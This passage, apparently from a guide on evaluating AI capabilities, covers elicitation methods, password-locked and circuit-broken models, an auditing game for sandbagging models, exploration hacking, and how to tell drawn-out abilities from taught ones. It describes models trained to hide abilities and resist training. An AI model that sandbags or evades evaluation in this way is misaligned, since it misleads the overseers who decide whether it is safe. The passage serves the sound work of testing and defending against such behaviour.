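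Without the separation in step 6, an evaluator can mistake luck for improvement. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on each of 20 tasks, and the evaluator tries 20 new prompts that have no effect. The chance that at least one prompt scores 25% or more is about 59%. An evaluator who reported only that score would wrongly conclude that the prompt had more than doubled the model's performance.

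The usual safeguard is to divide the tasks into two groups before starting. The evaluator develops prompts and scaffolds on one group, fixes the final version, and runs it on the other. If a test task has a broken file, the evaluator can repair it and run the task again. But if the evaluator reads the failed test runs and adds a hint to the prompt, those tasks have become development tasks, and the evaluator needs new test tasks to get a fair score. The two groups also have to be similar. A scaffold developed on ten-minute puzzles may not keep track of the work in a ten-hour task, and its failure there would be weak evidence about what the model can do.

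Tuning on the test tasks biases scores upward, so it weakens a claim that a model lacks an ability less than a claim that it has one. A model that still scores zero after such tuning has failed despite an advantage. The bias is a bigger problem when the model scores somewhere in the middle, because the evaluator can't tell how much of the score would carry over to new tasks.

UK AISI also uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. This fits the earlier advice to state a budget first.

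### Models with a password

If a model still fails after an evaluator has followed every step, it may lack the ability, or the methods may be too weak to bring it out. Trying the same methods on other ordinary models won't show which is true, because nobody knows for certain what those models can do either.

Evaluators test their methods on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known property. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) introduced the type that most later experiments use. The researchers trained a model to perform well when the prompt contained a set password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Evaluators can measure the hidden ability directly by using the password, then test whether an elicitation method recovers it without the password.

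A convenient measure of success is the share of the gap that the method closes:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% without the password, 80% with it and 65% after elicitation, the method has recovered 45 of the 60 percentage points hidden by the lock, or 75%. A result above 100% means the method did more than undo the lock.

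In Greenblatt and colleagues' terms, password-locked models *possess* a capability, because some reasonable prompt would bring it out, but do not *exhibit* it by default. They are therefore suitable for testing whether a method can elicit abilities that some prompt could bring out, but less suitable for testing tools or long training runs that extend what a model can do.

### Recovery from a few demonstrations

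Greenblatt and colleagues' main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. The tasks were writing code, solving math problems, explaining code errors and answering multiple-choice questions. Without the password, the models usually imitated a model with 1 billion parameters.

For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a written solution shows the model how to work through a problem, while a single letter shows it very little and is easy to memorise.

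The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on a mediocre model's demonstrations outperformed that model but often stayed far below their own performance with the password, however many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the task of explaining code errors, even training on correct reference answers left a large gap, probably because the models couldn't imitate them well.

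Training on one subject often unlocked others. After 512 demonstrations from a single area of mathematics, the models did as well across mathematics as if the demonstrations had covered every area. Training worked much less well when the demonstrations came from a subject that the lock had not covered.

For reinforcement learning, Greenblatt and colleagues used a simple method called expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 640 solutions, a grader scored them, and the model was fine-tuned on the best 64, so each run needed 32,000 graded solutions. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model almost never found a right answer. When the researchers locked a model so that it produced random text without the password, reinforcement learning recovered none of the ability, although the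 model still had it.

An evaluator who has only a grader should therefore check the success rate at the start of training. A flat training curve is fair evidence against an ability if the model sometimes succeeded at the start. If it never succeeded, the curve would be flat whether or not the model had the ability.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared more elicitation methods on models whose hidden abilities were harder to elicit. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built "circuit-broken" ones, which were also trained to disrupt the internal activity behind the hidden ability when the password is missing. They ran one test with multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction and another with programming problems.

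On the multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, and combining them helped, but steering did not work. On the programming problems, only fine-tuning and anti-refusal training recovered the ability in the circuit-broken models. An evaluator who tested prompting only on multiple-choice questions would have trusted it too much. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning wherever possible, anti-refusal training if there are no good demonstrations, and a combination of worked examples and prefilling if the evaluator can't train the model.

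Two follow-ups in 2026 complicate that ranking. Niyigaba and colleagues ran several methods on four models built in the same way, two password-locked and two circuit-broken. In each pair, one was based on a plain Mistral model and the other on a version trained to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Locked, plain | Locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, plain | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
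|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

On both password-locked models, five worked examples in the prompt beat fine-tuning by a wide margin. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only a small number of demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier advice. The results also varied a lot between runs. Fine-tuning all weights of the plain locked model averaged 28%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Fine-tuning can still be the best method when there are enough demonstrations, but prompting with worked examples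 is worth trying even after a weak fine-tuning run.

The last row of the table is Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which trains only some of a model's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. They chose heads whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads when the model underperformed. The method's results varied less between runs than those of ordinary fine-tuning, but choosing the heads requires a comparison between honest and underperforming behaviour.

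*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) argues that steering failed in the earlier study because it shifted the activations by some amount instead of setting them to the right value. In one small model, the value along the relevant direction was −28 in the locked state and +68 in the unlocked state. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved the value about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero, a common form of steering, did not go far enough and recovered about a third of the gap on average.

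Setting it to the unlocked value recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. In three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, this recovered 99%, 94% and only 44%. A direction calculated from school science questions even unlocked knowledge of hazardous biology.

To find the unlocked value behind these figures, Le and colleagues recorded the models' activations with the password present, but a real evaluator has no password. When they built a reference without the password, recovery of the hazardous knowledge fell to about 28%. A steering direction from a model told to underperform also didn't work on a model trained to do so, so an evaluator can't simply borrow one from an easier case. Steering can undo this kind of lock, but an evaluator would still need some examples of the model performing honestly.

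On one circuit-broken model, steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When the model had to write its answer, much of the text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% when the researchers counted only coherent answers. If a claim is about writing working code or useful instructions, the method has to be tested on that kind of output.

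### An auditing game

The experiments so far tested whether a method could unlock a model known to be locked. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the auditors did not know which models were underperforming. A red team at UK AISI and its partners prepared five models. Two underperformed unless their prompt had a particular feature. The other three were benign, but two of them had odd behaviors, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. The auditors, a blue team of three or four people, had to identify the underperforming models and the tasks on which they underperformed.

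The tasks covered general reasoning, coding, expert science questions, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe. One model, Cedar, underperformed on nearly all of them by imitating a weaker model, while the other, Oak, underperformed only on the hacking puzzles.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' activations, but could not train anything. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and said it was confident that only Cedar was fit for deployment.

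Prompting caused much of the difficulty in telling sandbagging models from benign ones. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, expecting the sandbagging models to improve more. But many prompts helped the benign models just as much, and different models responded to different prompts. Cedar improved less than some benign models. The only correct detection came from a prompt that raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 8 points.

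Tests on the activations did better, detecting signs of deception in Cedar across many tasks. But the benign models' odd behavior also triggered the tests, and the team didn't trust the results enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each task, it took one correct solution from a stronger model, fine-tuned the tested model on it repeatedly and kept the version that scored best. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached when unlocked, and the team identified it correctly. The team ran out of time before training Oak on a hacking puzzle, but when the researchers did this after the game, one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points. One correct demonstration of the evaluated task thus restored full performance in both underperforming models.

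The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Its final estimate was 49% for both Oak and Maple, and anything up to 50% counted as a verdict of "benign", which was right for Maple but wrong for Oak. The individual results are therefore more informative about the methods than the count of two out of five.

Training on other tasks had mixed results. A demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking puzzles and 41 on tic-tac-toe, but Oak's score on the hacking puzzles did not change after training on reasoning or coding. Training on almost any task can thus unlock a model that holds back on everything, but a model that holds back selectively needs a demonstration of the evaluated task itself. Anti-refusal training did not raise either model's score, although it worked in *The Elicitation Game*. Taylor and colleagues think earlier studies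 succeeded because their anti-refusal examples were closer to the evaluated tasks.

Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some benign models. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on the science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. In tic-tac-toe, most models approached 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could replay the winning game. Oak gained 35 points on the hacking puzzles, about 270% of the 13 points it gained from the hidden trigger, so most of that gain can't have come from removing the lock. Keeping the best-scoring version from each run also favours lucky results, for benign models as much as for the others.

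Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect. Removal is usually what matters for a capability claim, because an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into a network needs its full score and doesn't need to know whether the earlier low score was deliberate. Whether it was deliberate matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust the model.

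### From trained-in locks to natural failures

All this evidence comes from models that someone deliberately trained to underperform. There is less evidence that models underperform on purpose without such training. Niyigaba and colleagues cite work by Alexander Meinke and others in which models did so in artificial test scenarios without being told to. Taylor and colleagues doubt that today's models could do this undetected without special training, though they don't rule it out. They also describe how developers might cause underperformance by accident, for example by trying to erase dangerous knowledge but only teaching the model to hide it.

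A lock made by brief fine-tuning may be unusually easy to break. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on the weak model's own poor answers, and accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Almost any further training apparently weakens the lock somewhat. They also trained very small models that had the lock from the beginning, and these took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though still not many.

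Greenblatt and colleagues trained their password-locked models to give strong answers whenever the password was present, so the lock hid a complete, well-practised ability. Most natural failures probably involve skills that the model has never combined. For example, a model might be able to read a debugger's output, recognise a memory error and write a short exploit, yet never use these skills together in an attack. A single demonstration cannot switch on a routine that the model has never used. Eliciting the attack may take a scaffold, long training or a better strategy, and success with password-locked models is weak evidence that an evaluator would find the right one.

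In one experiment, Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to underperform whenever they seemed to be under evaluation. Steering removed the underperformance almost completely when it showed up in a single answer letter, but when it was spread over a longer written answer, steering failed to restore fluent, correct answers in three of four usable runs.

Demonstrations may be missing too. Nobody can write the correct answer for open-ended research, or for tasks on which a model would outdo human experts. Fine-tuning on another model's solutions can also disrupt how a reasoning model has learned to think. If someone can grade the results, the evaluator can use reinforcement learning instead. But in *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that resisted reinforcement learning by avoiding successful attempts, although fine-tuning on good examples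 quickly brought the ability back. If nobody can grade the results either, the evaluator has to train on checkable tasks and hope that the training carries over, and Oak is a reason not to rely on that.

Natural failures can also be easier to detect or overcome than a lock. The red team built Cedar to withstand prompting, while a model that misunderstood the answer format would improve with one clear example. A model that has to reason about whether to hold back may reveal this in its written reasoning, but Cedar's habit of holding back was built in, so it didn't need to reason about it. Results on locked models therefore don't set a simple upper or lower limit on how well a method works elsewhere.

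Evaluators can make the test more informative by varying the locked models. They could include models that underperform broadly or only on selected tasks, locks instilled in different ways, and tasks with short and long answers. They could also include honest models to check for false alarms. If a method recovers the hidden ability in every locked model, that is a reason to think it would also have removed a similar lock in the target model. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the method succeeds and how often it raises the scores of honest models.

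For abilities spread across partial skills, past elicitation failures may be a better test than newly locked models. For example, GPT-4 Turbo had trouble with buffer overflows, which Project Naptime's scaffold later overcame. Nobody had hidden that ability on purpose, and its extent is now known. A team could take only the model and the original set-up and see how much of the ability they can recover in a fixed number of staff hours. Few such cases are on record, and the team would have to be unfamiliar with the published solution.

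## Telling an ability that was drawn out from one that was taught

Suppose a model fails all 50 attempts to write a working exploit, then succeeds in 30 of 50 after an evaluator fine-tunes it on 200 solved examples. The scores don't show whether the model had the ability all along or learned it from the examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, and that more training data can raise the score in either case.

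For some claims, it hardly matters whether the ability was latent or taught. A group that has the weights and the 200 examples and can afford the training can use the fine-tuned model either way. The origin matters more for claims about the deployed model, for instance when customers can only send it text. If the ability was latent, some prompt might bring it out, so the success after fine-tuning is a warning about the deployed model too. If the training supplied the ability, customers would have to supply the same information themselves. Donoway and colleagues add that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability, while having to teach one is a higher and more predictable barrier.

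### Do trained models solve anything new?

Researchers have debated this question mainly for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a program grades a model's answers to mathematics or coding problems. To see what the training added, they give the trained model and the base model it started from many attempts at each problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains how to interpret the results. If the trained model does better with one attempt but no better with hundreds, training has mostly shifted probability between solutions the base model could already produce. If the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts, training has expanded the range of problems it can solve.

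Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
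|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training more than quadrupled a model's success rate on a single attempt at the training problems, but when given 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved slightly fewer than it had before training. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a batch of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of the 20.

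A model can guess a numerical answer if it has enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school word problems, the base model answered 25 correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts each, and it had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They conclude that the base model limits what its trained version can do. But in their tests, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. An evaluator who fine-tunes on a stronger model's solutions therefore has more reason to suspect that the training taught the ability than one who trains with only a grader.

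In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 school word problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They sampled 64 answers to each problem from the original model. On average, 23.5% of these answers were correct, and the model solved all 29 problems at least once.

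This is good evidence that the ability was drawn out for those 29 problems. But a model that succeeds in nearly a quarter of its attempts is far from its limit, so the test was unlikely to detect an ability that had been taught.

Much of the apparent improvement in a second model was in formatting. The model was rewarded only if its answer appeared inside a set marker. A short training run raised the share of answers with a marker from 9% to 53%, and the share that were both marked and correct from 5% to 17.5%. The share that were correct regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. A much longer run raised that share from 30% to about 41%, which Du and colleagues regard as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

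### Tasks that start at zero

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, chose tasks that their model never solved. They adapted a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a small programming language for the solutions, so the model could not have memorised any programs. The prompt explained the language. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept robots whose tape contained a given colour pattern. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these in 128 attempts.

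Training on 742 such puzzles with a pass/fail reward achieved nothing, because every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with the rate of complete solutions still below 1%. They then switched back to the pass/fail reward. The success rate changed little for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply. The final model solved all 100 test puzzles.

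The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit never led to a complete solution. Practice on other puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles were closely related. Puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model well, while equally difficult ones that treated the colours as binary digits did not.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems that needed one operation each and tested them on 800 problems that needed two to five. They generated the problems in four artificial symbol systems. In one, letters stood for digits in base 7, and the model had to add moves forwards and backwards.

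They call a task infeasible if the success rate is below about 2.3%, because a model with a higher rate would very probably succeed at least once in 128 attempts. They call it feasible, or reliably solvable, if the rate is at least 12.5%, or at least one expected success in eight attempts. Of the tasks that the original models never solved in 128 attempts, 22.6% became feasible after training, with an average success rate of 60%.

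The explanation is that success rates multiply across steps. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, it completes the chain 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of the time. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the model completes the chain 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the time. In the experiments, success did fall roughly geometrically as problems got longer.

Wang and colleagues call the result a genuinely new capability, but their own example shows that whether it looks new depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts, but a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. A user who could check 1,000 answers would probably not need the training. "Reliable" is also a generous description at the lower end, where a success rate of 12.5% gives only a 66% chance of at least one success in eight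 attempts.

### How far the studies conflict

The four studies started from very different success rates and used different training.

| Study | Success before training | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 9.9% on one attempt, 67.2% in 256 | Pass/fail on similar problems | More reliable, slightly narrower reach |
| Du and colleagues | 23.5% on one attempt, 100% in 64 | Pass/fail on mathematics problems | All 29 problems fixed |
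| Sun and colleagues | None in 128 | Partial credit, then pass/fail | All test puzzles solved |
| Wang and colleagues | None in 128 on the selected long problems | Pass/fail on single steps | 22.6% became feasible |

Their findings are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Pass/fail training can only reinforce successes, so a model has to succeed occasionally to learn from it. That is why it made no progress on the tape puzzles and did not teach Yue and colleagues' model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Sun and colleagues overcame this by rewarding progress, and Wang and colleagues by training on steps that the models could sometimes do.

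Researchers still disagree about whether the base model sets a limit for reinforcement learning in general. The tape puzzles are a clear counterexample at 128 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on training language models, also found that reinforcement learning mostly sharpened existing behaviour, but it restricts the finding to the training recipes it tested. The limit may be even looser for agents. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites work by Zhai and colleagues in which agents trained over several rounds of interaction went beyond what their base model could do.

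Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that before training a model, researchers should measure how often it produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. If it can do both, reinforcement learning should mainly make it more reliable. If it can carry out the steps but almost never combines them, it may need help combining them, and if it lacks the steps, someone has to teach them. In Qu's experiments, small models that had mastered every step could still fail to improve with reinforcement learning when they never produced a complete solution. Reinforcement learning helped substantially after a modest amount of training on worked examples of combining the steps.

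*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) describes a finding by Yang and colleagues that problems with the same starting success rate can still end up with consistently different rates after training.

### The free-energy account

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to distinguish eliciting a capability from creating one without relying on the type of training. They say training elicits a capability if it makes the model more likely to do what it could already do in practice, and creates one if it extends what the model can do in practice.

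They describe training as a trade-off between pleasing the trainer and staying close to the original model. Let p₀(y) be the original model's probability of giving response y, and q(y) the trained model's. Each response has an "energy" E(y), which is low for responses that the training favours. Training then tries to minimise

F(q) = average of E(y) under q + β × KL(q ‖ p₀)

where KL measures how far the trained model has moved from the original, and β sets the penalty for moving. The formula resembles free energy in physics, which balances energy against entropy. The best solution is

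q*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(−E(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies the original probabilities by a factor that depends on how much it favours each response.

In reinforcement learning, the energy is the negative of the reward. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.1. The odds of a right answer then grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right ends at about 96%. One that starts with a one-in-a-million chance ends at about 2%, and one that starts with no chance stays at zero. If β were 0.05, the one-in-a-million chance would rise above 99%. These figures describe the best possible solution, which training may never find if the model doesn't produce a right answer along the way.

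Li and Liu distinguish four regimes. The studies above supply several of the examples in this table.

| Regime | Before training | What training has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model often behaves this way already | Make the behaviour stable | Using a requested answer format |
| Tail reweighting | Success is rare but appears in many attempts | Select and reinforce the successes | The school word problems |
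| Barrier-crossing discovery | Success needs a series of unlikely steps | Reward progress, search or use feedback | The tape puzzles |
| Unsupported | The model has no route to success | Add information, tools or a different kind of training | A private fact that the model never saw |

Both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can either draw out an ability or create one. Fine-tuning may create an ability if its examples come from a stronger model or a long search, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the original model mostly draws out abilities the model already has. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but they credit the whole process, including the search and feedback, rather than the reward alone.

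### Rare or absent?

An evaluator can't tell a rare output from an absent one with a finite number of samples, as Qu points out. Language models assign at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so almost no text is "unsupported" if that means a probability of exactly zero. Li and Liu therefore use "accessible support", meaning what the model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. They admit that there is no single way to estimate it and that it depends on the model, the sampling method, the scoring and the budget.

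If Sun and colleagues made 128 attempts at each of the 100 tape puzzles in the test set, they saw 12,800 failures. A model that succeeded once in 100,000 attempts would fail all 12,800 times with 88% probability. But during training the model made 768 attempts per step, or about 346,000 over the 450 steps before the breakthrough. At the same success rate, about three of those would have succeeded even without improvement. The initial score of zero therefore doesn't prove that the original model could never have produced a correct program.

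Sampling settings can also make a solution look absent. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that limits each next token to the most likely candidates, up to a combined probability of 95%. If a solution needs a token outside that group, the model will never produce that solution, however many attempts it gets. A less restrictive setting would make the solution possible, though perhaps still very rare.

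An evaluator with access to the original model's probabilities can calculate how likely it was to write a known solution. The total probability is hard to interpret because it is tiny for any long text, and there may be many other correct solutions. Yue and colleagues therefore compared probabilities per token. On two competition problems, the base model gave its trained version's answers about the same probability per token as the more typical of its own answers. This suggests that the trained model was using kinds of reasoning the base model already used, although two problems are a very small sample.

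Li and Liu's criterion gives a usable answer only for a fixed number of attempts, because a task can lie outside a model's accessible support at 128 attempts and inside it at 100,000.

### Checks for a taught ability

The easiest check is to measure how much of the improvement the original model can match without training. Du and colleagues gave their base model a few solved examples in the prompt. On school word problems, its accuracy rose from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On harder mathematics, the examples raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after training. Prompting therefore produced nearly all of the gain on word problems but only about a third of the gain on harder mathematics. The rest of the gain on harder mathematics could be new ability or existing ability that a better prompt would have drawn out.

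Steering can serve the same purpose. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to gain it. They compared the activations of a small base model and its fully trained version, and used the difference to steer a larger base model. Steering raised the larger model's score on a mathematics test from 61.1% to 71.3%, while its fully trained version scored 67.8%. Most of the ability was probably already in the larger model, because one steering direction per layer seems unlikely to hold much mathematics. Training still played a part, since the directions were derived from a trained model.

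If only training works, the evaluator can count the examples and estimate how much information the model took from them. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure called excess description length:

EDL = total loss on the training examples, each measured just before the model learns from it − n × final loss per new example

Here n is the number of training examples, and the loss is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's predictions. The result estimates how much generally useful information the model absorbed.

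Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes/no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and both end at 0.1 bits on new questions. The first reaches that level after ten examples, so it absorbs about 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. The second improves steadily over 800 examples, during which its loss averages 0.45 bits above the final level, so it absorbs about 800 × 0.45 = 360 bits. The first model's pattern looks more like elicitation, even though both models have the same scores before and after training.

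However, a small total of information does not prove that an ability was drawn out. The code for a four-digit lock contains only about 13 bits, but a model that learns it from an example has been taught something new. Donoway and colleagues also warn that learning the answer format causes an early improvement unrelated to the ability. The number of examples alone can mislead, because one long solution may contain a complete method.

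Testing the model on tasks outside the training set helps distinguish an ability that was drawn out from one that was taught. If training on 200 examples of memory errors also improves the model's attacks on websites, the training probably removed a general obstacle, such as refusal or low effort. The evaluator should grade format separately from correctness, though. When Du and colleagues trained a model on school word problems, its strictly graded score on harder mathematics rose by 13 points, but its score for correctness alone rose by only 3 points.

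Taught abilities can also spread to related tasks. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write bouncing-ball simulations for six basic types of problem. It then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two types, up from almost none, but still failed on qualitatively different motion. The held-out tasks therefore need to be quite different from the training examples. If the model improves only on the trained task, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have been holding back on that task alone, as Oak did in the auditing game.

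The most direct check is to give the same training to a model known to lack the ability, ideally one of similar size and general skill whose developer removed the subject from its original training data. If this model does as well as the first after the 200 examples, the examples are enough to teach the ability. If it improves much less, the first model probably had relevant knowledge already. Some improvement is likely either way, since even the harmless models in the auditing game gained from training.

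Another option is to train the same model on different behaviours and compare how many of its weights need to change for each. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 but let only some of the trainable weights change. With 5% of them, the model learned to express emotional distress, a known hidden behaviour, about as strongly as with all of them. It needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence. But Gemma could presumably write Greek already, so this method seems to measure how close a behaviour is to what the model does by default, rather than whether the model has the ability.

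Finally, the evaluator can compare how much training the model needs to show the ability with how much a control model needs to learn it from scratch. If the model needs 200 examples and the control needs 20,000, what the model had already learned reduced the number of examples needed by 99%. The control should already have learned language, so an untrained network would be a poor choice.

### Treating the line as one of cost

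Evaluators can't observe the boundary between a rare ability and an absent one, so it makes sense to report how much effort and money it took to bring the ability out. Others can test a claim such as "The model succeeds in 60% of attempts after training on 200 examples, at a cost of $500", and anyone who could afford the training can get the information they need from it. This kind of report also allows for degrees, since an ability that needs a better prompt is easier to bring out than one that needs 200 examples, which is easier than one that needs 20,000.

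The main objection is that the effort needed to get an ability out of a model doesn't show whether the ability was already there or was taught. A model can learn a lock code with little effort, even though the code was never latent. An ability can also be fully present and still take a lot of effort to recover, as with the locked model that wrote random text and gained nothing from reinforcement learning.

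There is also some direct evidence that the mechanisms differ. Du and colleagues reproduced most of the formatting gain by steering the base model. Steering the internal features that its arithmetic depended on recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points gained in training.

Whether fine-tuning drew out an ability or taught it also affects predictions that the cost of fine-tuning can't settle, such as whether a prompt could replace the fine-tuning, or whether removing a subject from the training data would prevent the ability in the next model. The cost is enough for a claim about people who can fine-tune the model, but for a claim about a deployed model that people can only prompt, evaluators should also report the results of the checks. If the checks leave the ability's origin unclear, the developer should not assume that customers can't elicit it.

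## Calculating how much a failure should change the estimate

If a model still fails after an evaluator has tried the available methods, the evaluator can then calculate how much the failures should lower the probability that the model has the ability. A failure should lower it a lot if a model with the ability would almost certainly have passed, but only a little if such a model would probably have failed too. Failures can be strong evidence when mathematicians have proved how often a test works, as they have for one test for prime numbers.

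### A test with a proven detection rate

Encryption software often needs a large prime number. It picks a number at random and runs the Miller–Rabin test, which looks for proof that the number is composite (a product of smaller numbers). If several attempts find no proof, the software treats the number as prime.

Each attempt uses a randomly chosen number called a base. To test 91, the software halves 90 until it reaches an odd number, here 45. It raises the base to that power and divides the result by 91. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1 or 90. (When the software can halve more than once, a prime may instead give a remainder that reaches one less than the tested number after repeated squaring.) Base 2 leaves a remainder of 57, which proves that 91 is composite. Base 10 leaves 90, so the attempt with that base does not detect that 91 is composite (7 × 13).

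A prime passes the Miller–Rabin test for every base, while an odd composite number fails for at least three quarters of the bases. Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) explain in *Prime and Prejudice* that the probability of an odd composite number passing for t random bases is therefore at most (1/4)ᵗ. For ten bases, this bound is 1 in 1,048,576.

This is the chance that a composite number would pass, not the chance that a number that passed is composite. Bayes' rule connects the two by multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result if the number is composite divided by its chance if the number is prime. About 1 in 355 random odd 1,024-bit numbers is prime, so the odds that the number is composite start at 354 to 1. Ten passes reduce them to at most 354 to 1,048,576, or about 1 to 3,000.

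The same rule applies to an evaluation that a model has failed:

odds after = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-positive rate)

The detection rate is the chance that the evaluation finds the ability in a model that has it. The false-positive rate is the chance that a model without the ability passes. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% probability that the ability exists, and the false-positive rate is zero. If the detection rate is 80%, one failure lowers the probability to 7.9%. If the detection rate is only 40%, one failure lowers it only to 20.5%.

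In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (2005), Halpern and Pucella extended the theory of algorithmic knowledge to algorithms that make random choices and are sometimes wrong. The 1994 version of the theory assumed that an algorithm always gives the same output when asked the same question in the same state. Halpern and Pucella call an algorithm (α, β)-reliable for a statement if it answers "Yes" with probability at least α when the statement is true and at most β when it is false.

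A test is (α, β)-reliable for a statement if it returns a positive result with probability at least α when the statement is true and at most β when it is false. One round of the Miller–Rabin primality test is (3/4, 0)-reliable for the statement "this number is composite". A capability evaluation is a similar test for the statement "this model has the ability".

In Halpern and Pucella's theory, a failure gives the statement a weight of evidence of at most (1 − α) / (2 − α − β). With α at 0.8 and β at zero, this is one sixth. They stress that the weight is not a probability, because it leaves out how likely the statement was beforehand. If nobody can agree on a starting probability, they suggest asking which starting probabilities would justify acting on the result. For example, a "Yes" from a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable algorithm makes a statement at least 90% likely if it was at least 1% likely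 before. Similarly, one failure on a test with an 80% detection rate brings the probability that a model has an ability below 5% only if it started below about 21%.

For Miller–Rabin, α comes from a theorem about every odd composite number. Evaluators have no comparable theorem covering every way a language model might have an ability, so they have to estimate α or do without it.

### The rule of three

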